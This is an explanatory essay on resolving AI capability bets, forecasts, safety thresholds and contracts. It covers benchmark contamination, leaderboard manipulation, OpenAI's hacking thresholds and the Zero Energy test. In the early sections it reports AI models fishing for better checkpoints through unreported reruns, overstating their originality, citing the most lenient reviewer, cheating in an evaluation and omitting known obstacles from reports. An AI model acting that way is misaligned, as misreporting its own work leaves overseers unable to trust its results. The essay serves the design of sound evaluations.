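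Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best ones. This is the same as the leaderboard problem, except that the system does the selecting. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns. Both models also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate, but a resolver can discard the extra points without knowing the motive.

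The remedy is for someone else to run the final method several times, run the old method equally often, and compare the averages. This takes a lot of compute when each run takes days.

A separate study gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors review the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had also used several automated review tools and gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts. They cited it in their final reports. If a bet had required only that "a reviewer recommends acceptance", that tool's recommendation might have met the criterion.

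Newer models don't necessarily report their work more candidly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

### Pressure on the verdict

A developer may have some control over what an evaluator can publish about its product. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and says their review didn't change its conclusions. The post's frank account of the cheating supports this. But METR says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A bet that depends on such a report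 should require that the evaluator can publish its verdict without the developer's approval.

More people can try to influence a public leaderboard. Some prediction markets use Arena's ranking to decide which company has the best model, so a trader can bet on a model and then vote for it. If a model had won half of its 3,000 votes, another 90 in its favour would raise its score by about 10 points. Singh and colleagues found that the models shown most often appeared in up to 34% of a day's match-ups, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. A trader would need about 265 match-ups to meet a model 90 times at the first rate and about 2,700 at the second. The trader would also have to recognise the model from its answers and avoid detection by the site. This attack is hypothetical, but it could be worth trying if enough money were at stake.

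Companies can influence such a market more easily by choosing when to release their models. In November 2024 a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. A market would have paid out on OpenAI if it used the ranking on the 20th, and on Google if it used the next day's. Private testing also lets a company's staff see likely scores before other traders do.

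The leaderboard's operators can affect the result too. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in match-ups without any announcement, although the official list of retired models had only 47. Removing opponents can change the scores of the models that remain. Since September 2025, LMArena has promised in its policy to keep a public log of changes to the method, so traders can at least see what happened. To make a market harder to influence, a drafter could use the average score over the last 30 days and require the winner to lead by more than the margin of error.

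### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Works against | Doesn't catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, secret items | Contamination | Training on similar items | Writing items; outsiders can't look for faults |
| Protocol registered in advance | Publishing only the best score | Contamination | Developers can no longer fail in private |
| Full logs | Cheating; overstated reports | Cheating that leaves no trace | Reading time; may reveal items or trade secrets |
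| Independent rerun | Lucky scores; overstated reports | Contamination | Computing; access to the model |

Keeping test items secret prevents models from training on them, but it can also hide faults in the items. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tasks and tests. If nobody outside can read a test's items, faults may stay in place for years. A sensible compromise is to keep the items secret until the verdict, publish them afterwards and write new ones for the next test.

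New test items don't stay new for long. Two newer models that came out before Owen and Bye finished their write-up showed signs of having memorised the paper behind the human method. Developers can filter known test items out of their training data if the items carry a unique marker, but outsiders have to trust them to do it.

Rerunning a test can also give a misleading score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the same open model, GLM-4.6, scores about 80% on a science test through some hosting companies and below 40% through others. A low score in a rerun therefore doesn't prove that the developer exaggerated. Whoever repeats the test should first check that the host is running the model properly.

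For a bet with enough money behind it, a drafter could combine the safeguards like this:

> Before seeing any tasks, the developer names the model version and settings. An independent evaluator then gives the system 200 unpublished tasks, written after the model's training ended. Two outside experts have checked that each task is solvable as worded and that its tests reject incomplete answers. If the system reaches the pass mark, the evaluator gives it another 200 new tasks, and only the second score counts. An attempt counts as a failure if the system looks up hidden answers or interferes with the grading. The evaluator keeps full logs of every attempt, has an AI judge flag suspicious ones, and reads the logs of the flagged attempts and of 20 random successes that the judge didn't flag. If any of the 20 involved cheating, the evaluator reads the logs of all the successes. The evaluator publishes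 both scores, and then the tasks, without needing the developer's approval.

If 10% of the unflagged successes involved cheating, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If each task takes five hours to write and check, at $100 an hour, the 400 tasks would cost $200,000. Two friends with $100 at stake can get much of the same protection by using problems from a contest held after the model's release and counting only the first attempt.

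## Deciding unclear cases after the event

Even careful criteria leave some results that nobody planned for. The resolver then has to decide with the outcome in view, and often with somebody's money or reputation at stake. It helps to work in a fixed order:

1. Find the original wording and collect the evidence, with the date and conditions of each result.
2. Go through the wording clause by clause and mark each clause as met, not met or unknown.
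3. Ask whether the literal answer also answers what the author wanted to know, and write down any difference.
4. Choose a verdict: yes, no, partial credit, delay or annulment.
5. Publish the verdict with its reasons, and allow a week or two for objections before making it final.

### Ten forecasts, scored early

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence whether AI would be able to do ten tasks by the end of the year. Each of five areas had an easier task, which she gave about an 80% chance, and a harder one, which she gave about 20%. In August the blog published her verdicts as of August 13 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), which she reached with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

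| Task | January odds | August verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Win at *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not done |
| Make a coherent 4-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Not done, but on track |
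| Make a film of over 10 minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done, but possible by December |
| Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the trashiest ones on sale | 80% | Probably done |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure or a visual novel as good as named favourites | 20% | Clearly not done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Write a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish | 20% | Ambiguous, but beaten "in spirit" |

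Cotra's odds implied five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). August 13 was about 60% of the way to the deadline, so at an even pace AI would have done three by then. Only Pokémon and the Olympiad problem were clearly done. The count rises to three with the visual novel, four with the paper and five with the party. Cotra felt that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, which roughly fits a count of four. Her conclusion therefore depends a lot on how she handled the unclear cases.

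The Pokémon verdict was one of the easier ones. Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to a ten-year-old's time. She also argued that Fable learned more efficiently than a child, because a child's brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second and a model does only about 4 × 10¹¹ for each token (roughly, a word fragment). At those rates, Fable would have to process 2,500 tokens a second to match the child's computing. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary by a factor of 100 or more, and the January forecast didn't mention computing. It did limit how much the harness could help, a condition Cotra didn't discuss in her verdict.

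In the January post, the task for the card game *Slay the Spire 2* is to reach a win rate comparable to a top player's, while in the August post the comparison is with a top player who has been playing for 50 hours. The change didn't affect the result, because even agents with a harness built for the game had won none of 21 runs at the third-lowest difficulty. But an agent that matched a 50-hour player would have passed the August version and perhaps failed the January one, so resolvers should work from a saved copy of the original post.

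### A party that nobody had reported

By August, AI seemed able to do each part of organising a children's party, but Cotra knew of no case where an agent had done the whole job. Fable thought somebody had probably used an agent to do it without publicising it. Sol thought this unlikely, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view.

She was much surer about the wedding, because she would have heard of the first one that an AI planned from start to finish. Suppose a resolver starts out 50% confident that somebody has done the task. If there is a 90% chance that she would have heard about such a wedding, her confidence falls to about 9% when she hears nothing (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If there is only a 20% chance that she would have heard about a party, it falls only to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

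The January rules help with the party because they are about what AIs are able to do, so the lack of a documented case doesn't settle the matter. Cotra worried in August that the job might take more computing than anyone would want to pay for, but her January post allows a budget comparable to a person's fee for the same work. If a party planner charges $500, the agent may use $500 of computing. For tasks that are hard to test, she planned to rely on the opinions of friends who understand current AI. Having an agent plan three real parties would provide better evidence and wouldn't be very expensive.

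For the 4-minute video milestone, Fable's first answer was that AI had already succeeded, and several start-ups seemed to sell exactly this service. When Cotra asked the models for the best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. A resolver should ask for a specific example first, because an advertisement shows what a company wants to sell, and a model may repeat the advertisement's claims.

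The visual novel was judged more generously than the party. Fable and Sol pointed to games on sale that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that most of them took more human work than one paragraph of instructions, but thought a good harness could meet her strict conditions. Both verdicts therefore depend on a guess about what AI could do if somebody tried. Existing examples come closer to the game than to the party, which justifies some difference in treatment, but a resolver who accepts "could do" for one task should apply the same standard to the other.

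### The paper and the proofs

By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed them. Cotra decided that AI had clearly beaten her forecast about a publishable paper. When she posted about it on X, several people replied that they doubted an agent could explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. She then said it was unclear whether AI had literally beaten the forecast, but she still felt it had done so in spirit, because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

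Her account of what she meant is more believable because it worsens her score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the answer is no and 0.64 if it is yes. She still has some stake in her account, though, because fast progress supports her warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could come within the year.

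The literal condition could outlast the year. Cotra noted in August that AI agents still wrote so poorly that it might remain unmet in December. A verdict that separates the mathematics from the writing would tell readers more than either "yes" or "ambiguous":

> As of 13 August 2026, this forecast stays open. AI agents have produced new mathematics that proof checkers accept, which is most of what the author wanted to know. But the forecast also requires an agent to write a publishable paper about such a result without human help, and nobody has shown this. It resolves yes if someone does by 31 December, and otherwise no. Either way, we will record that agents produced the mathematics before the deadline.

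### Strict and purposive readings

A *strict* reading applies the words as written, while a *purposive* one interprets them in light of the question's purpose. Metaculus' *FAQ* favours strictness and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters have only the text to go on, so if the resolver departs from it, someone who read it carefully gets a bad score. Strictness also makes verdicts easier to predict and limits the resolver's power.

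But a strict reading can give an answer that everyone knows is wrong. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes markets on executive orders in which an order must appear in the US Federal Register by noon the next day. If the president signs an order but the Register publishes it late, the market resolves no.

On Polymarket, voters settle disputes through a system called UMA. According to the guide, they also consider the "spirit of the market", meaning what a reasonable participant would have understood at the start. In a market on whether somebody ate a sandwich, a hot dog doesn't count, even though some definitions include it. This protects traders from technicalities, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides what was reasonable. Until July 2025, a small group had disproportionate influence over these interpretations. The results could also be inconsistent. Two 2025 markets,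 on a motor race in Detroit and the Democratic primary for mayor of New York, could be resolved by a consensus of credible reports. UMA voters insisted on official confirmation for the race but accepted the reports for the primary.

A purposive reading can also count against a forecaster. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marked this "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. A strict reader would first have asked whose code he meant.

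Strangers betting money need a strict reading more than a researcher scoring her own forecasts does. A reasonable compromise is to use the milestone's purpose to choose between readings that the words allow, but never to overturn clear words. People will still disagree about which words are clear. "Write a paper" seems clear enough, since any ordinary reading includes the writing. Under this rule, Cotra's last task was not yet done in August.

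### Partial credit, delay and annulment

Partial credit suits cases where the evidence is mixed. The market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* allowed for it. If nobody demonstrated the ability and no late negative result appeared, the market would resolve to its author's probability that an existing AI could do it with four months of one engineer's work. If the author chose 70%, each "yes" share would pay 70 cents on the dollar. This avoids treating an untested ability as absent, but traders have to predict the author's opinion, so the author promised not to trade.

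Resolvers should wait when better evidence is coming. The criteria should set separate deadlines for the event and the data. Polymarket's earthquake market for July 2025, for example, allowed until 7 August for a qualifying quake to appear in the official list. An AI question could likewise require a run by 31 December and a published score by 31 January. Cotra's August scoring was provisional, because a task could already be settled as done but couldn't be settled as failed until the deadline.

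Annulment discards everyone's forecasts, so it should be a last resort. Metaculus uses "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened and "Annulled" when the question is unclear even though the facts are known. It also annuls questions that have no workable way to resolve no. Suppose a question resolves yes if a report appears and is annulled otherwise. A forecaster who thinks the event has a 30% chance should answer 99%, because only a yes will be scored. "Has an AI organised a child's party?" would have this problem unless its criteria said it would resolve no if no credible report appeared by a fixed date.

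Traders who are losing have a reason to ask for annulment. A contributor to Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that a trader's demand for annulment is strong evidence against annulling the market, and that people should ask about unclear wording before they trade. That is a good default, though some wording looks clear until an unexpected product arrives.

This may have happened to a question in the *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest*, which Metaculus ran with Scott Alexander. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether they could do so through any of several major AI interfaces before 2026. It opened on 10 January, and about 1,300 people forecast on it, giving it a 75% chance. Metaculus annulled it on 30 January, a day before contest entries were due. The question page gives no reason. One plausible cause is Operator, a web-browsing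 agent that OpenAI released to its top-tier US subscribers on 23 January. An agent that can click through a website can probably order coffee, and the question's title doesn't settle whether that counts or whether a feature limited to an expensive subscription is available to "US residents". One Astral Codex Ten reader, whose favourite question this had been, took its failure as a lesson in how hard it is to include every necessary exception. If Metaculus had published an explanation, later drafters would have known which exception was missing.

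Another 2025 forecasting exercise, a survey with 421 participants, asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. According to Epoch AI's review of the survey, the organisers left the question unresolved because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April. A strict reader could have resolved it as no, since OpenAI never raised the level, but that would have rewarded people for predicting low risk when the company had only stopped reporting it under that heading.

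### When the data are wrong

The same survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025, meaning that month's revenue times 12. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters had started from a figure of $4.7 billion for 2024, but the OpenAI part dated from August. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion.

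The mistake didn't change the final revenue, but it made the forecasters look worse. Cotra forecast about $17 billion by multiplying the baseline she was given. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $23 billion, which is still too low but much closer. The mistake would have been a bigger problem for a bet on growth. Revenue grew about 6.5-fold from the first baseline and 4.8-fold from the second, so "revenue will grow at least fivefold" would have been true or false depending on which baseline the resolver used.

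Cotra's forecast for December 2026 has a similar problem. She predicted $110 billion and called it roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the 2025 figure, and a fivefold increase would be over $150 billion. The resolver should score the $110 billion, since she stated it as her median, and mention the discrepancy.

A source can also correct a result after a question has been scored. Epoch AI first gave the best 2025 result on OSWorld, a test of computer use, as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points, and would have reversed the outcome of a bet on whether the score would reach 70%. Question writers can prevent most of these disputes by naming the source, the date to check it and the deadline for corrections. Metaculus allows an equivalent source if the named one disappears, and Polymarket's voters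 ignore obvious glitches, such as a price feed that briefly shows bitcoin at $1.

### Letting language models resolve questions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can resolve forecasting questions. AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about news, business and politics in autumn 2025, and other agents resolved them in January 2026. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, a fourth agent running Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

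A human expert then checked 100 questions and found four errors. Bosse and colleagues added one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the count (5 ÷ 102) to estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. That error rate is good for news questions, but it gives about a 39% chance of at least one wrong verdict in ten questions.

The agents were worst at recognising when to give no verdict. The expert thought three of the 100 questions needed annulment, and the system had annulled one of them. It annulled only five questions in the full set, but the expert's sample suggests that nearly 60 (range about 16 to 126) should have been annulled. The tie-breaker made all five annulments. The Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

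The agents also had trouble establishing that something hadn't happened. If the United States had attacked Greenland, any search would reveal it, but a new entry on a sanctions list may get no press coverage, and the agents struggled to use the databases that would show it. Many AI milestones are similarly easy to miss, because an AI system may do something for the first time in a private trial, or a company may describe it only deep in a technical report.

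The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI help, so checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours. Checking only the 131 disputed ones would take about 28 hours. Leaving the rest to AI is sensible if people also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because agents that run the same model can all make the same mistake. Newer models will probably make fewer errors. Metaculus forecasters give a 70% chance that AI will be resolving the site's questions by 2030.

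### Why easily specified tasks flatter AI

Cotra chose her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she points out that this also makes them disproportionately easy for AI. One reason is that developers can often turn an exact definition of success into a score and train a model on it. Such tasks also tend to come with all the information needed to do them. An Olympiad problem states everything the solver needs, whereas a wedding planner has to find out which relatives aren't speaking to each other. Cotra's results fit this pattern, with AI well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but only roughly on track in logistics.

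Forecasting sites also favor questions that are easy to resolve. Metaculus' *Question writing* says the site rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so "Can an AI check this proof?" is more likely to be accepted than "Can an AI run this school well?"

Suppose 20% of the tasks in an economy are easy to specify. In one year, the share of these that AI can do rises from 40% to 80%, while its share of the other tasks rises from 20% to 30%. A list of easily specified milestones would show the share of tasks AI can do doubling. Across all tasks, that share would rise from 24% to 40%, which is still a big change but a much smaller one.

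The bias affects Cotra's own comparison less, because she knew what the tasks were when she set the odds. The ease of the tasks would explain AI beating her forecasts only if she underestimated how much that ease would help. But she can't infer that AI is equally far ahead of expectations on work that nobody has managed to turn into a forecasting question. She was cautious about this, and didn't automatically raise her odds on more extreme milestones such as the near-full automation of AI research, which she had put at 10% for 2026.

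A drafter who wants to measure general progress could pick the tasks before deciding how to test them. For example, 50 people in different jobs could each name the last task that took them more than two hours. The drafter would then write criteria for as many of the 50 tasks as possible and publish the rest as tasks with no test. If AI did 24 of 30 testable tasks, an accurate report would give 24 successes, 6 failures and 20 unknowns, meaning that AI can do between 48% and 88% of the whole sample.

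## When a safety rule or a contract depends on the milestone

Forecasters can leave a task marked "unknown" if nobody has tested it, but a company whose safety rules depend on the answer still has to decide whether to release its model, hold it back or keep training it.

The two possible mistakes are also no longer equally bad. If a resolver gets a $100 bet wrong, the wrong person gets $100 whichever way the mistake goes. If a company wrongly decides that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it loses some weeks of sales, but if it notices a real crossing too late, criminals may already be using the model. If noticing a crossing late is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should apply the stricter rules whenever the chance of a crossing is above 1/21, or about 5%.

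The resolver usually also has a stake in the outcome. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels for hacking

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Its purpose is to prevent "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These are the two levels for hacking:

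| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Have strong security and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical | It can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |

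A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. The clairvoyant would have to ask how many systems count as "many" and how a "hardened" target differs from a "reasonably hardened" one.

OpenAI began acting before any model had clearly reached either level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company then started planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

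The move to Critical took less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Acting when a level cannot be ruled out puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, which the arithmetic above supports.

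On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

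One browser and one operating system are weak evidence for "many" systems, and someone who had bet on "no" would have objected. They could also have cited the outside tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These objections might justify waiting for more evidence before settling a bet, but OpenAI was right to say yes when a safety rule depended on the answer.

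In 2025 OpenAI had promised to halt development at this level until it had specified suitable safeguards, but it hadn't worked out what they would be. In *Path to Astra* it described the safeguards it considered necessary and judged that Astra had them. It had held back some large training runs, and it restarted the main one on 28 August and released the model on 3 September. The wording of the threshold never changed, but OpenAI decided what crossing it would require only once a model had reached it, and then judged its own compliance. It did delay parts of Astra's development when no outsider had forced it to. The commitment would have been stronger if OpenAI had specified the safeguards before it had a product to release.

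### What the Zero Energy test showed

An independent tester offered public support three months later. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, describes a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Its staff had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier simulations, but they planted none in this one.

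The models were told to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and got no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut its other run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

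At 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. An attacker who can retry can manage with a much lower rate. At $168 per run, a model that succeeded 10% of the time would cost about $1,680 per success on average.

The conditions limit what the result means:

| Condition | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Whether a member of the public could get the same help |
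| The network had automated protection but no security team | Whether the models could avoid detection or act faster than defenders |
| A faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems from the start | Whether they could have broken in from outside |
| Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent patches | Whether they could beat a fully protected, up-to-date network |
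| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | How well they would do in a typical company, which has more ways in but is harder to navigate |

Turning the safeguards off was right for this purpose, since a capability threshold is about what the model can do if its safeguards fail or someone steals it. The lack of a security team in the test matters more for judging real attacks, because defenders would have had most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

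The router mistake makes it debatable whether the models met the second Critical condition, which requires an "end-to-end" attack. They had no login credentials, but they could make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, a position that a real intruder would normally have to gain first. A strict reader could say that they had skipped the first stage and that the condition remained unproven. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute still considers its results support for OpenAI's Critical rating. That seems right as a safety judgement, especially because OpenAI's evidence about browsers and operating systems didn't depend on the router. The institute plans to test the two starting positions separately in its next version, which would settle the question.

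Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

### Warnings that come early enough

Zero Energy was a poor early-warning test because its pass rate went from 0% to 100% in one step. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it, and Astra, released in September, solved it in every run that finished. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

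Counting partial progress helps because the number of completed steps can start rising well before the first complete success. An earlier and easier simulation from the AI Security Institute divided an attack into 32 steps, which its staff thought would take a person about 20 hours in total. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

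A warning level also has to be far enough below the danger threshold that the next model can't cross both at once. Suppose a company had set its danger threshold at 60% on Irregular's easy challenges and its warning level at 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 14%, wouldn't have set off the warning, and Astra, at 63%, would have crossed both levels at once. To give any warning before Astra, the level would have had to be 14% or lower. A level that low would bring more false alarms, so the response to it should be a small step, such as more frequent testing during training.

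Early warning is even harder in biology. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical level if it can help experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without a person. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between non-novel and novel weapons.

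Testers can study the lower level by comparing how beginners with and without AI help do on harmless laboratory tasks. They can't safely test the higher level directly, so they have to use proxies, such as how well a model plans harmless experiments, and then argue about how much of the dangerous ability those proxies capture. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. The sudden change on Zero Energy supports his doubt. It happened in a field where testers can build a realistic target and watch a model attack it, and they have no such target for new biological weapons.

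### When AI research counts as automated

Companies also set thresholds for AI that speeds up the development of better AI. In April 2025, OpenAI took self-improvement out of its "model autonomy" category and made it a separate category with High and Critical levels. A model's ability to survive and copy itself became a research topic without such levels, because OpenAI considered the threat model immature. The same revision dropped persuasion. Such changes can be reasonable, but anyone who relies on a company's threshold should name the version.

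A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, for which OpenAI gives two indicators. The leading indicator is an agent better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a full generation of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace kept up for several months.

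The lagging sign is easier to measure but comes too late to serve as a trigger. If the company waits 12 weeks to confirm that the pace has lasted, it will have built three new generations by then, and the rule to halt development would apply to models far beyond the one that crossed the threshold.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an AI would reach the threshold if it could either "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In March 2025 the company split these criteria into two levels, with the job as the lower one.

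Anthropic first relied largely on automated tests of research skills, but its models outgrew most of them. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, none of them thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. By the arithmetic used for clean test runs, this result is consistent with up to 17% of similar employees thinking it could.

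The small sample matters less than two other weaknesses. The employees know the work better than any outsider, but they work for the company that a "yes" would restrict. They may also have different ideas of what an entry-level researcher does. Anthropic could reduce both problems by listing the tasks that a new researcher completes in a typical quarter, collecting anonymous answers about each one and having an outsider publish the results.

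According to a later estimate based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision. In the freelance projects, an AI judge overrated work almost threefold. An error of that size here would mean the true figure was about 9%. There is no evidence that Claude made such an error, but people could check a sample of its ratings.

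The share of projects that Claude leads can mislead even when it is measured perfectly. Suppose staff lead 100 projects a month, and Claude then takes on 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have started. Claude now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, but it hasn't replaced anyone.

Cotra's idea of "parity" addresses replacement directly. In a footnote on Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as the stage at which the top AI company would sooner lose its entire human technical staff than its AI agents. Her January forecast used a slightly different milestone, in which firing everyone would slow the company by 25% at most. She thinks the two will happen at about the same time, but they can come apart:

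| | People and AI | People alone | AI alone | Parity? | Slowed by 25% at most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 20 | 30 | Yes | No |
| Company B | 100 | 90 | 80 | No | Yes |

The numbers are units of research per month. At company A, people and AI depend heavily on each other, so losing either would be disastrous. At company B, either can do most of the work alone.

A figure of 26% isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic has reached parity. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so losing it would slow that work too. And the company might achieve little without people to choose projects and notice mistakes. Since nobody will dismiss a company's entire staff to find out, a more practical test would give the same list of research problems to a team without AI and to agents without people, then compare the results after two months. This would probably overstate the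 agents' ability, because they wouldn't have to choose the problems, which is part of the job.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-known contract to depend on an AI milestone was between OpenAI and Microsoft. From 2019, OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early finding that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft from a late one. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording.

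OpenAI's charter publicly defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", without a way to measure it. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported a more concrete test from a 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI didn't then expect an annual profit until 2029, so the target looked far away.

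An accountant can add up profits, but the reported wording was about the *ability* to generate them, which raises the same problem as "can". The definition is also a poor test of AGI, because a narrow but very popular product could earn $100 billion, and a generally intelligent system would earn nothing if its maker gave it away. The definition makes more sense as a commercial term, since it kept OpenAI from ending the arrangement before the investors could have received their money.

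In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added an independent resolver, an expert panel that would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Less depended on the verdict than before, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. But a "yes" would still have ended Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, which otherwise ran to 2030. It would also have ended the revenue-sharing arrangement, although payments would have continued for longer.

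Neither company would have wanted to let the other decide when AGI had arrived, because so much money depended on the date. If a company pays its partner 20% of $60 billion in yearly revenue until AGI arrives, each month's delay in the verdict means the company pays its partner another $1 billion.

The panel could reject a false declaration, but under the published terms it could not act until OpenAI made one. That suited this contract, because OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI too early. It would work badly for a safety threshold, where the company has a reason to stay silent and the resolver needs the power to start a review.

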